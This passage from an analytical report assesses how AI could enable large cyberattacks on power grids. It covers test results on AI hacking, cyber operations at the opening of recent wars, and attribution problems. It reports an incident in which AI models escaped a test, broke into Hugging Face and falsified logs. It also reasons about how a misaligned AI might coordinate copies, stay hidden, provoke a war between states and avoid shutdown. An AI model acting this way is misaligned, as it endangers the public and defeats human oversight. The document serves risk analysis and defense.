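| Spain and Portugal 2025, accident | 60 million | 15.5 | 930 million | 5.5% |
| United States and Canada 2003, accident | 50 million | 48 | 2.4 billion | 14% |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | 168 | 16.8 billion | 100% |

Even the 2003 blackout did far less than $100 billion of damage. To reach that figure, an attacker who set off a cascade as large would also have to keep the power off for days while thousands of engineers tried to restore it.

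GovAI judges attacks that do $10 billion of damage "qualitatively easier", perhaps because a single successful cascade might be enough. The larger scenario works out at about $6 of damage per person-hour without power. At that rate, $10 billion corresponds to 1.7 billion person-hours, or 50 million people without power for about a day and a half. That lies between the Iberian blackout and the North American one. The cost per hour probably rises as food spoils and water pumps stop, so a short blackout might do somewhat less damage than this rate implies.

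NotPetya, the 2017 malware outbreak, cost ten billion dollars. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of GovAI described it as potentially the costliest cyber attack in history. Recent attacks on power companies have been tiny by comparison. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that in July 2026 suspected Iranian hackers shut down a small British generator for four days, with no noticeable effect on the country's supply. It was reportedly the first time that foreign hackers had completely shut down a British generator, according to LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days*. As of March, the United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid, according to McDonnell's *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (2026).

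### The Lloyd's scenario

In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published a similar scenario, *Business Blackout*. In it, hackers damage 50 generators, blacking out 15 states and Washington, D.C., and leaving 93 million people without power, according to Insurance Journal. 24/7 Wall St. (2015) reported that the estimated cost to the American economy ranged from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion.

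The lowest of those figures is more than twice GovAI's, though it covers slightly fewer people. Part of the gap may come from the wrecked generators, which would slow the grid's recovery. The rest reflects how rough any estimate of a blackout's cost is.

Lloyd's wanted to know how insurers would cope with a rare and expensive event. It gave the scenario a "benchmark return period" of 200 years and said that such an attack was technologically possible but not necessarily likely, according to Fortune (2015). If that means a 0.5 percent chance each year, eleven years without such an attack would be about 95 percent likely (0.995^11), so the absence of one since 2015 is almost no evidence about whether Lloyd's was right.

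The scenario's most demanding assumption is how many generators the attackers could target. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that only 10 percent of the targeted generators had to fail to cause the blackout. If the 50 damaged generators were that 10 percent, the attackers had targeted about 500 without being stopped. Van der Merwe's study is largely about how hard that would be.

### Dozens or hundreds of targets

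Van der Merwe examined two ways of causing the larger blackout. The attacker could physically damage essential grid equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. Neither has a single narrow technical bottleneck that an AI could remove to put the whole attack within reach. The limit seems to be operational, because an attacker would have to combine many different abilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

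Attacking one power company would not be enough, however large the company. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models attacks on single American utilities, the largest with 7 to 9 million customers. One modeled outcome is a loss of 3 to 5 gigawatts of demand, with about 1 million customers losing power. Assuming 2.5 people per customer, an attacker would need about 40 successful attacks of that size to reach 100 million people, and would then have to keep all of them without power for a week.

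Hackers have already attacked dozens of small sites at once. The attacks in Poland in December 2025 hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, and a coordinated attack in the summer of 2026 hit more than 30 community water utilities in the United States. Electricity kept flowing in Poland. Some American towns lost water pressure or had flooding, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), which counted disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven states over six months. Hitting many targets is therefore only part of the difficulty. Small sites tend to have little money for security, whereas the largest power stations and substations have staff watching them, and each has its own mix of equipment.

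A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, would probably not remove the need for coordination in an attack on the grid. Worms like NotPetya do their harm by damaging data, and a company that has lost its data can often go on delivering electricity. Turning off the power and keeping it off depends much more on the particular site. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series covers data-damaging worms separately, in a study by John Halstead and Luca Righetti of how AI could help people build them.

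### The work behind a campaign

An attack on this scale takes months or years to prepare because much of the work must be repeated for each target. Suppose breaking into one well-defended power company and learning how to disrupt it takes 10,000 hours of skilled work, or about five people working for a year. A hundred such companies would take a million hours, or about 500 people working for a year.

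A team that size is out of reach for a criminal gang, but it is less than a tenth of the staff that the US military's central cyber unit had in 2018. This fits GovAI's view that the strongest states may already be able to carry out the $100 billion attack. About 1,400 AI copies could do a million hours of work in a month if each worked around the clock at the pace and standard of a skilled person. Current models are faster than people at some of this work and worse at other parts, so this is only a rough guide to how much labor AI might replace.

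AI could help most with getting into a company's networks and learning how its equipment works. Both take a lot of reading and trial and error, which many copies of a model can do at many companies at once, and each copy can read a technical manual in seconds. AI will do less well where the important facts are not written down, such as how an experienced operator would respond to an unusual instrument reading.

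Staying hidden is harder with more targets. If each company had only a 2 percent chance of discovering the intruder before the attack, the chance of going unnoticed at all of a hundred companies would be 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. One discovery might be enough to ruin the plan, since other companies would be warned and start looking. AI could improve the attacker's odds by speeding up intrusions, which would leave less time for discovery. If the chance of discovery fell to 0.2 percent per company, the chance of going unnoticed at all hundred would rise to about 82 percent. But a hundred AI agents that work alike may make the same mistake everywhere.

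The attacks would also have to come close together. Once the first region lost power, operators elsewhere could disconnect their vital equipment from outside networks, a step CISA advises them to prepare for. Copies of one AI with a shared plan should find it easier to coordinate the timing than rival teams of hackers in different offices.

More labor would not obviously help an attacker predict the result. ENTSO-E's panel of experts, with the operators' own records, needed almost eleven months to explain how the Iberian blackout spread. An attacker would have to predict a cascade with poorer information and no rehearsal on a live grid. Good simulations could narrow the gap. They could also lead the attacker to hit more targets than necessary, which would again make it harder to stay hidden.

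AI may help an attacker least in preventing repairs. Lohn notes that human operators stand between an attacker and the physical effects, and that people help systems recover afterwards. A repair crew with a truck and a radio can keep working when its company's computers are down.

### What AI models have done in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has published the most detailed public measurements of how well AI can hack. It estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

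In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat the faster trend. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours.

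AISI warns that the exact numbers are uncertain because only six tasks are that long, few human experts have timed themselves on them, and each task tests one skill in a closed setting. AISI also capped how much text a model could process, which lowers the scores. Its cyber ranges, which are practice networks built for an attacker to try to get through, are more informative about long operations.

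The first two ranges gave the AI initial access to the network and had no defenders. One, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The other, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It is the AISI range most like a power station, and Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier version of the model had failed, but AISI found that it got stuck on the ordinary office systems before it reached the industrial part, so its failure isn't evidence that industrial equipment is especially hard for AI.

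AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has strong security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved it, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability on its own risk scale, and AISI thinks the results support that rating.

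According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. At the median price, attacking a hundred networks like Zero Energy would cost under $17,000. If real targets cost a thousand times as much, the total would be under $17 million, still a small sum for a government. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses and test them with experiments, which no model had done on its earlier ranges.

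Twelve successes in 12 runs on one network are less conclusive than they look. A model with a true success rate of 90 percent would manage that more than a quarter of the time, and the runs say nothing directly about a different network. AISI also listed several ways in which it had made the task easier:

- It switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. This matters for a criminal who rents a model, but less for a government that trains its own.
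- Automated protection was running on the computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
- The network was small, with no real users, no old systems and no connection to cloud services.

Old systems and careless users would probably help an attacker, so the last item partly has the opposite effect. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets or human guidance could improve them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told organizations not to read the results as proof that AI can reliably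 break into any well-defended company or evade a capable security team. But he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of British companies unaided.

Zero Energy contains no power equipment. A test by Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells cyber services, comes closer. Its engineers built an isolated copy of a factory, with hundreds of devices including real industrial controllers, and set eight objectives for leading AI models. Help Net Security reports that the models achieved all eight. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the outer defenses to acting among the control systems. In the last test, a model took over a robotic arm and moved it.

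The models began without documents about the site, which suggests that learning an unfamiliar plant may take an AI much less time than it takes people. Firewalls and other protections slowed them, and one controller at first rejected a stop command, but the models often found a way around these obstacles. They mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done. Staff had to approve any action with physical effects, and nobody was trying to restore the plant. The test also covered only one factory, so it left out the coordination that van der Merwe thinks matters most.

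Frenos, a vendor, gave ten AI models information about simulated water and electricity systems and asked them to plan attacks. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reported that the three best commercial models produced workable plans about nine times in ten. The best foreign model that anyone can download did so 36 percent of the time. Frenos found that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have, so a plan that looks workable on paper might fail in a real attack.

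Each of these tests covers a single network. No published result shows an AI keeping hidden access to dozens of companies for months, or keeping a grid down while its operators fight back. The usual tests would miss these abilities if AI had them, because a simulated network that took five months to build covers only one small company.

### AI in real intrusions

In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large spying campaign carried out almost entirely by AI, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). By mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in one Asian country. Both operations were mainly intrusions, and stealing information from many offices is easier than breaking something in each of them at an agreed time.

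The case closest to a misaligned AI occurred in July 2026, when a model under test escaped its test environment, found previously unknown weaknesses and broke into another organization's working network. Booz Allen calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts many of the world's AI models. The model showed some of the abilities needed for a campaign against the grid, but a campaign would also require a lasting aim and hundreds of successes.

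An intrusion in Mexico shows how far AI has got in attacks on infrastructure. The attackers used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to map the networks of several government organizations, and the AI identified a system at a water utility as a route toward the physical equipment. Investigators at the security company Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached the controls, according to Help Net Security. They concluded that AI had reduced the time and expertise the attackers needed but had not produced any new technique. Nobody has publicly attributed the attacks on American water utilities or the British generator to AI.

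So AI already does some of the work in attacks, but people still account for the worst physical damage on record. That record may soon be out of date, because the models that solved Zero Energy are only weeks or months old and attackers usually take time to adopt new tools.

### What AI gives defenders

The owner of a network can use the same models to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. AISI tried this on a staging version of its own cloud platform, and in two weeks its staff found and fixed several real problems. Owners have an advantage because they can give a model full access and the documents that an intruder would have to steal. They can also run the model again after every change.

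Lohn expects small and medium-sized organizations, which run much of the critical infrastructure, to benefit most, because they cannot afford many experts. Many recent victims were small sites of this kind. But a utility cannot always quickly fix the weaknesses that a model finds. Haigh now wants organizations to close serious gaps within hours instead of days. A company can update an office laptop that fast, but it may have to shut down a generator to update its controls.

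Haigh advises taking systems off the internet or replacing them if nobody can scan, update or monitor them properly. He also wants organizations to rehearse cutting off and rebuilding damaged systems while essential services keep running. He acknowledges that none of this advice is new. It works against an AI for the same reasons it works against people, since a model cannot reach a machine that has no connection to it, and a good backup shortens an outage whoever caused it.

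Defenders can prevent a national blackout without stopping every intrusion. If the attacker needs a hundred successes and defenders stop 30, the grid might fail in some regions and survive in others, which could then help the failed ones restart. Defenders who found one intruder could also tell the rest of the industry what signs to look for. The Council on Foreign Relations described efforts to share such information across American utilities as in their infancy. AI could make that sharing much faster. The UK's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, plans a national system of AI agents to flag threats to infrastructure, which LBC reports should be working within five years.

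Grid operators also use AI to predict demand and disturbances, and better forecasts let them schedule reserves before the system comes under strain, according to CSIS's *AI for the Grid*. Those reserves help during a cyber attack as well as during a heat wave. But AI systems are easy to fool, as Lohn points out, and replacing human operators with them would remove a barrier that an attacker cannot hack.

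For the next year or two, attackers may gain more from AI than the grid's defenders do. An attacker can adopt a new model the day it is released, while utilities buy equipment they expect to use for decades. Haigh said that models anyone can download trail the best ones by four to six months, so he expects abilities like those of the Astra models to spread during 2027. American utilities are unlikely to replace much of their old equipment by then.

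### Which attackers AI would help most

Developers and governments sometimes decide in advance that a model with a certain dangerous ability must have extra protection. Van der Merwe thinks the ability to carry out the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed at that scenario alone. An AI that let unskilled people coordinate attacks on hundreds of power facilities would probably create more serious dangers in other fields too, and the warning would come too late. An ability to cause $10 billion of damage might be a better trigger.

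AI would make a large attack on the grid easier for the strongest states, but they may already be able to carry one out. GovAI thinks that fear of retaliation or escalation is the main thing restraining them outside an active conflict. Making an attack easier would not remove the target's ability to retaliate, so the effect of AI on the risk is unclear.

The states in between have the most to gain from AI. A country with a few hundred good hackers can harass small utilities but probably could not run a hundred complicated operations at once. AI might make that possible. Some of these countries are weak enough that a large attack on a great power would be reckless, though they might consider one against a neighbor or as a last resort.

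A misaligned AI would have the easiest time supplying the labor, because it could use copies of itself that share a goal and need no training. If coordination is the main constraint on an attack, it would limit such an AI less than any other attacker. But the copies would need to use computing power without being noticed, and extra labor would not solve problems such as predicting how failures would cascade and stopping repairs. Practice would make both easier, but practicing on a real grid would expose the AI.

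Preparing an attack also involves less risk and work for a government that is already fighting, or certain that it soon will be. The threat of retaliation deters it less, and its troops may need only a few hours of darkness in one region. That is a much smaller attack than the $100 billion scenario, and a state might not need AI to carry it out.

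## What cyber attacks achieved at the start of recent wars

Since 2022, governments have several times used cyber operations to blind an opponent just before sending in missiles, aircraft or troops. Those operations helped the forces that followed, usually for a few hours. State hackers' attacks on electricity supplies with no military follow-up have achieved very little.

### Blackouts that no army followed

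On 23 December 2015 hackers cut the power in parts of western Ukraine for up to six hours, until crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. A second attack, in December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The war had already begun by then, as Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and was backing an insurgency in the east. Russian forces did not exploit either blackout, and Russia gained no territory and no known concession from them.

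Both attacks may have been tests or warnings, in which case they could have achieved all that their planners wanted. They were also early examples of this kind of sabotage, and later attackers might do better.

The attackers in Poland ten years later achieved less, since the power and heat stayed on. According to CERT Polska, they had enough access to interrupt generation at the wind and solar farms they attacked, but losing all 30 at once would not have destabilized the national system. At the large heating plant, security software blocked the program meant to destroy the company's data. Suspicious activity in that plant's network went back to March 2025, so if the same group was responsible, which investigators could not fully confirm, the attempt failed after about nine months of preparation.

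The attackers had more success at a smaller heating plant, in an attack that Poland did not disclose until August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how they shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at the plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. Staff reacted quickly, the outage was short and nobody lost heating. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in, then published advice for other operators with similar equipment.

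It is still unclear who the attackers were. CERT Polska's evidence points to a group linked to Russia's FSB, whereas the security companies ESET and Dragos have moderate confidence that it was Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence (The Hacker News, 2026).

### The satellite network and the invasion of Ukraine

About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's government and army used the network for long-range communication. The attack also cut off operators' remote contact with thousands of wind turbines in Germany, though they kept running.

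Russia's opening cyber attack on Ukraine worked, at least briefly. But a former American cyber operator quoted in Breaking Defense's *How US cyber operators could take on Iran in cyberspace* uses it as an example of what not to do. In this account, the attack caused short-term havoc but deprived Russia of a valuable source of intelligence and pushed Ukraine to adopt Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Starlink was faster, cheaper and easier to carry, and Russian intelligence had no access to it. Ukraine might have switched anyway once bombs began to cut its cables, so the attack may be only partly responsible. Either way, the attackers gained little, because the advance on Kyiv failed.

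In October 2022 Sandworm tried to combine hacking more closely with missile strikes. It disrupted power in part of Ukraine while Russian missiles were falling, then added to the damage with data-destroying software. By then the missiles were doing far more harm to the grid than the hackers were. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, argues in *Layered Ambiguity* that this is normal because, once a military operation has begun, bombing a power station is more certain to work than hacking it. Hurel considers hacking more useful for reconnaissance and for confusing the other side as forces first move in.

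### What cut the power in Caracas

Early on 3 January 2026, American forces flew into Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said the city's lights "were largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have." General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had been "layering different effects" to clear a path for the raid. Many news reports concluded that hackers had blacked out the capital. Fortune (2026) attributed the blackout to manipulation of the grid's control systems and ruled out bombed towers and severed lines.

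The physical evidence does not fit that account. The day after the raid, the state power company, Corpoelec, named two damaged substations and several transmission lines that were out of service, according to Correo del Orinoco's *CORPOELEC denuncia ataque al Sistema Eléctrico Nacional tras hechos del sábado*. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm in wars, located both substations. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* reports damage at a third substation, on a military base. Videos showed large bullet holes, wrecked equipment, oil leaks and fires. The grid engineers and security specialists who reviewed this material for CyberScoop agreed that the damage could explain the outages without any hacking.

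Supporters of the hacking account rely mostly on Trump's remark and on anonymous officials. An infrastructure expert told Axios that power failed only in the areas where the raid took place (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026). Careful hackers could have done that, but gunfire at the local substations would have the same effect.

The length of the outages is a better clue to their cause, because a utility can usually reverse a hacked shutdown quickly but has to repair a burned substation. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan digital rights advocate whose colleagues were in the country, told CyberScoop that very few areas got their power back within minutes and that others waited a couple of hours. Corpoelec was still listing neighborhoods without electricity the next day, though the company, owned by Maduro's government, had reason to stress the destruction.

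American hackers took part in the mission. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), Rudd, who heads Cyber Command, praised staff for integrating "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission. He did not say what the effects were, and they may have been aimed at something other than the grid. Matishak mentions air defense radar and handheld radios as well as the power supply in *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*.

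Physical strikes damaged the grid and probably caused the longer outages, while hacking may have caused some shorter ones. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, suggested to CyberScoop that hackers could have briefly shut equipment down so that more of the missiles got through, and the missiles then caused lasting damage. No public evidence confirms that this happened.

The blackout was probably not decisive, whatever caused it. RUSI's commentary points out that the raid depended on disabling Venezuela's air defenses, which jamming or bombs could do whether or not the city had power. The country's power grid was also unusually weak. In 2019, a blackout that most experts traced to a fire and years of neglect cut power to at least 18 states.

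Spying may have mattered more than disruption. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told a cybersecurity conference in September 2026 that intelligence from cyber operations had allowed special forces to find Maduro and seize him within four minutes of landing (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*). His remarks favor his own agency.

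An earlier cyber attack may also have hit Venezuelan infrastructure. In December 2025 hackers took down the website of the state oil company, PDVSA, and reportedly interrupted its cargo deliveries. PDVSA blamed the United States, but independent researchers have not confirmed its claim. Even if PDVSA was right, the hack was not the first step in the conflict, because American forces had seized one of PDVSA's tankers a week earlier.

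### "First movers" over Iran

In June 2025 Cyber Command disrupted Iranian missile defenses while American bombers attacked three nuclear sites. The United States and Israel used the same approach on a much larger scale in the attack on Iran that they began on 28 February 2026, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. At a briefing two days later, Caine said Cyber Command and Space Command had been "the first movers," disrupting and blinding Iran's ability to "see, communicate, and respond."

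Caine did not say how long before the bombing the disruption began. According to the transcript, Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Trump gave the final order at 3:38 p.m. in Washington on 27 February, and major combat began at 1:15 a.m. the next day, which was 9:45 a.m. in Tehran. If the disruption began only after the final order, it preceded major combat by less than ten hours, and perhaps much less. More than 100 aircraft then attacked in a single wave, and the campaign hit over 1,000 targets in its first day.

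The best-documented cyber operation helped kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel had spent years hacking Tehran's traffic cameras and mobile phone networks. Intelligence officials learned that Khamenei would meet senior officials at his compound on a Saturday morning, and used the cameras and phone networks to confirm it. Hackers also disrupted phone service near the compound to stop anyone warning his guards. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, credits much of this account to the Financial Times. In RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, Hurel reports that a human source supplied part of the intelligence, and concludes that cyber operations are "only as good as" whatever accompanies them.

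The advantage faded quickly. Bombing disrupted the daily routines that the cameras had recorded, and Iranian leaders moved to bunkers. About four hours after the attack began, Iran's government shut down most of the country's internet. National traffic fell to about 4 percent of normal, according to CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*, which attributes most of the drop to the government's restrictions and possibly some to damaged cables. Uren suspects that this limits cyber operations in any war, since the better they work, the more reason the victim has to cut its connections.

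Caine's claim that Iran could not "respond effectively" was true only briefly, if at all. In the same briefing, he said that American and allied defenses had already intercepted hundreds of Iranian ballistic missiles, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that four Americans had died. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf on the second day. The administration later declared the operation over, but according to Just Security, the conflict continued.

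Several former cyber operators told Breaking Defense that they expected this. In a raid, hackers need to break something only once. In a long campaign, they do better to keep collecting intelligence, because attacking a system usually ends their access to it, and new access can take months or years to obtain. One said that once the shooting has started, a cyber attack is seldom much more effective than ordinary bombs.

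In a long war, hacking has one advantage over bombing because the attacker can undo it. A former military cyber lawyer told Breaking Defense that bombing a power grid disables it for the foreseeable future, whereas hackers could turn off one district when they chose and restore it afterwards. That might appeal to a government hoping for an uprising, which would not want to leave the people whose support it sought without electricity for months. Caine described attacks on communications and sensors, but did not claim that hackers had cut Iran's power.

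### The access China holds

The Chinese group Volt Typhoon has maintained access to American infrastructure networks but has not yet used it to damage anything. Its intrusions are therefore evidence of what a government might plan, but not of what a cyber attack at the start of a war would achieve.

American officials expect the plan to accompany a war. In the statement, Rudd accuses Chinese hackers of breaking into infrastructure to "pre-position for attack in a contingency or crisis scenario." Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told senators that the aim was to "disrupt military deployments and sow chaos," according to New Kerala's *US Cyber and Special Ops Now Central to Modern Warfare*. The American armed forces depend on civilian ports, railways and electricity to move troops and supplies overseas, so a government planning to invade a neighbor could see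 an advantage in disrupting them.

Delaying American reinforcements across the Pacific would be harder than blinding Caracas or Tehran. A raid needs the defenders to be confused for minutes, and an air force might need a few hours to get through. The reinforcements would take days or weeks to arrive, so the disruption would have to last about as long. None of the opening cyber attacks since 2022 has come close to that duration. China could try repeated attacks, but operators would be on guard after the first.

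Timing is also a problem. If China attacked American ports and power companies days before an invasion, it would lose the surprise the invasion needed, and it might bring the United States into a war its leaders were still debating whether to join. If China waited until the invasion began, the first damage would probably come from missiles, or from missiles and hackers at almost the same moment.

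### Whether 2026 shows a cyber-first pattern

Thomas Rid, then at King's College London and among the best-known skeptics of cyber war, argued in his 2013 book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* that what people call cyber war is really sabotage, espionage or subversion. Slate's *Cyberwar and cyberattacks* explains that, on this view, an act of war must be violent and must be a means of compelling an opponent, so a computer breach that "can't hurt or kill" does not qualify.

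Much of Rid's argument is about what to call these attacks. Even if Rid is right to call them sabotage, a conflict could still begin with a blackout. The argument is more useful as a warning against assuming that losing some computers is anything like being bombed.

According to the political scientist Erik Gartzke in *The Myth of Cyberwar*, hacking alone cannot conquer territory and can seldom force a government to give in, because victims repair the damage. He argued that to gain from hacking, an attacker must cause lasting harm or use physical force before the effect wears off. He therefore expected hacking to supplement armies. A summary of the argument in Good Authority gives the example of an air raid whose planners first disable the enemy's communications and radar, which is close to what Caine described 13 years later.

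The raids of 2026 persuaded some writers that cyber operations had become more important. *Trump’s New Cyber-First War Strategy* (Foreign Policy, 2026) begins, "Operation Epic Fury didn't start with bombs. It started with cyber," and its title presents this sequence in the Iran campaign as deliberate policy. Williams (2026) argues in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield* that cyber operations no longer only support other operations and increasingly shape the first phase of a conflict. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2026), the chair said that planners had built cyber effects into the Iran and Venezuela operations from the start.

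Foreign Policy and Williams are right about the order of events, but their examples do not refute Gartzke. In every successful case, hackers acted first because aircraft, missiles or troops were about to arrive. Shortly before the Caracas raid, Small Wars Journal (2025) reviewed the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the Israel-Iran war, and found that cyber operations had no meaningful effect on the battlefield, even though some of the world's most capable hackers took part. That conclusion seems too harsh after Khamenei's death, but it may still hold for long wars between armies.

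The evidence for a general pattern is also narrow. The United States carried out or joined all the successful opening attacks of 2025 and 2026, against two much weaker countries, and would very probably have broken through their defenses without hackers. The main sources are American officials who want credit for the operations or want to frighten enemies. The details that would show how much the hackers added are secret.

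Hacking also did not turn a peaceful relationship into a war in any of these cases. Russia had been fighting in Ukraine for eight years before the satellite attack. The United States had already bombed Iran in June 2025, and it had begun seizing Venezuelan tankers before it raided Caracas. The preparations were also visible. Before attacking Iran again, the United States spent a month moving two aircraft carrier groups, hundreds of fighters and thousands of troops into the region. Cyber operations opened new rounds of fighting, when both governments already knew that an attack was possible.

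Some attackers disable surveillance and defenses without hacking. Hamas opened its attack on Israel in October 2023 with a barrage of rockets and used small drones to knock out cameras and remote-controlled guns along the Gaza fence. Cheap drones could make this tactic more common, whether a government or an AI controls them.

### An attacker with nothing to send in

A misaligned AI without robots or human allies would be in much the same position as the hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 and Poland's energy sites in 2025. The hackers who attacked Poland targeted a country at peace, as such an AI probably would. Poland's repair crews could travel freely, and other European countries were ready to help.

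AI performance on test networks suggests that an AI might hack far better than the states in these wars did, which would help it cause a longer blackout. A blackout lasting weeks would be the kind of lasting harm that Gartzke's argument allows for. No state has shown that it can cause one with hacking alone, so the wars of the past decade are little guide to what would follow. An AI that depended on the same grid would have reason not to attack it.

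An internet shutdown like Iran's would hinder an AI more than it hindered the American and Israeli air forces, whose aircraft could keep bombing the country after it disconnected. An AI that acted only through networks would lose contact with much of the country, including any copies of itself running there, although those copies could keep working alone. A government that suspected an AI attack would also have more reason to disconnect than one facing bombers, because disconnecting might end the attack. Some governments could not disconnect quickly. Iran had already used shutdowns against protesters and had restricted the internet in January 2026, while the United States has many private networks and no central way to shut them all off.

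Spying is a more promising use of hacking for an AI with very little physical force. Israel spent years building the access that helped it find Khamenei, and the Caracas raid probably took months to prepare, but the killing of Khamenei and the capture in Caracas needed missiles or soldiers only briefly. An AI that could follow an official's movements through cameras and phones might need only one armed drone or one person willing to shoot. The first hostile act would then be a cyber operation that nobody noticed, and the first damage would be a killing, with the power grid still working.

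An AI could also use a government's army. If two states were close to war, it could disable one side's radar or phone network and leave the other to decide whether to attack. The attacking government might credit its own hackers or luck. This would be easier than causing a national blackout, but the AI would have to judge the crisis correctly. The satellite attack of 2022 helped Russia because its troops were already waiting at the border.

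## How governments would respond to an attack they could not trace

An AI that wanted one government's army to fight for it would need that government to blame someone else for the first attack. If investigators identified the AI, every country would have a reason to hunt for it. The risk to the AI of attacking openly therefore depends on whether governments could identify it, and on what they could do once they were sure.

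In March 2026 the US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, presented a strategy under which anyone who harms Americans "will face an American consequence", in cyberspace as elsewhere, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Prioritizes Protection Against ‘Foreign Adversaries’* (2026). A nuclear-armed victim might do far more than hack back, and a hostile government has cities, trade and soldiers to lose. A misaligned AI has none of these, so shutdown is the main consequence that could deter it.

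### Accident or attack

Governments cannot punish an attacker they have not identified, and it can be hard to tell whether an attack has happened at all. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email went down, the US aviation regulator grounded flights nationwide for four and a half hours, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency then had outages. The grounding was the longest halt to US air travel since September 2001, according to Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026).

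Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, said there was "zero evidence" that "nefarious actors" were responsible for the failures. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, replied that if this was a coincidence, it was the greatest in the history of the world. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford, said it was very unlikely that a single agent was behind all the failures but would not rule it out.

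A faulty router in Arkansas had brought down air traffic communications, and separate software bugs had caused the other outages, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. Experts blamed old equipment and the rush to patch weaknesses that AI models had found. Rumors of an attack had led people in the United States and Britain to buy up generators and emergency supplies.

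Investigators had a fairly easy job in November because the companies had intact records and no war was close. During a blackout with rival armies on alert, officials would have less evidence and less time. Frequent accidents also help hide an attack, because investigators will reasonably suspect another accident first.

Identifying the kind of attacker is easier than identifying its owner. When AI models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the company soon suspected an AI agent acting alone. It did not learn that they belonged to OpenAI until the following week, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

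OpenAI publicly identified its own models and helped Hugging Face contain them. A foreign government might keep quiet if its model escaped, or it could describe an attack it had ordered as an escape.

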